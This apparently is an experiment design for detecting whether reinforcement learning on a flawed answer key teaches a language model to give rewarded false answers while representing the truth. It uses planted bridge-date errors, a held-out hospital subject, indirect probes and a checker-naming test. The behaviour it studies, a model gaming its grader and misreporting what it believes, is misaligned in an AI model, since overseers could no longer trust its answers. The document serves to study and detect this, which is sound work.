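1. Choose several subjects for training, such as geography, sport and bridges, and a different one, such as hospitals, as the hidden subject. Keep its answers out of the rewards, the choice of settings and the decision about when to stop.
2. Before training, ask the model neutral questions on every subject, in several wordings, as in MASK. Record which answers are stable and how sure the model is.
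3. Train one copy with the correct key and another with planted errors in the training subjects. Put the errors on questions the model had answered correctly and consistently. Keep an untrained copy for comparison.
4. Ask all three copies new questions on the training subjects and the hidden subject, both plainly and under pressure to give a false answer. Repeat the neutral questions, then score everything with the hidden answers.

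Some planted errors should follow a pattern. For example, the key could give the year construction began as the opening year for every bridge. The other errors should be random, to show how much the policy memorises. Answers to the training questions are weak evidence, since any policy can memorise a key. The useful evidence comes from questions about bridges that weren't in training and about hospitals, whose opening dates the policy could get wrong in the same way.

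The neutral questions should include indirect ones, such as whether people could cross the bridge in 1933. The table shows how to read the results.

| Answers to new questions | Indirect questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as before | As before | The policy still reports what it represents, or it never learned the pattern |
| Follow the planted pattern | Follow it too | Training changed what the model represents, or the policy predicts the key everywhere |
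| Follow the planted pattern | As before | The policy gives the answer the key rewards while representing another |

The last row is the clearest sign of dishonesty. The first row is easy to misread as a success, because a policy that is sure of the correct year may never try the planted one. All its attempts then score 0, and the policy learns nothing from GRPO. If it gives the planted answer in 1% of attempts, a group of eight includes that answer only about 8% of the time. The designer should therefore count how often planted answers came up during training before concluding that the policy resisted them.

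The designer can test the middle row further by naming the checker in the prompt. This means training the policy with two keys that contain different planted patterns, and having each prompt state which key will score the answer. After training, the designer asks the policy the same new question twice, naming a different key each time. A policy that reports what it represents gives the same answer both times, so if the answer changes with the name, the policy is predicting the checker.

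Accuracy should be the least important measure on the hidden subject, because a model can score better by learning to reason more carefully without becoming more honest. It is more relevant to measure how often the model contradicts its stable neutral answers, how often it states a date it had no stable view on, and whether its stated confidence matches its success rate. The hidden set has to be large enough to distinguish differences in these measures from chance.

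A hidden subject is only a stand-in for questions nobody can check. Questions about hospital dates look like they have answers on record, and a policy might be honest about such questions but careless about others. A designer could add questions whose answers became available only after training, such as questions about the contents of a newly opened archive. The model can't be expected to know the answers, but its stated confidence should match the confidence it gave in neutral conditions, and the designer can use the opened files to check how often it was right.
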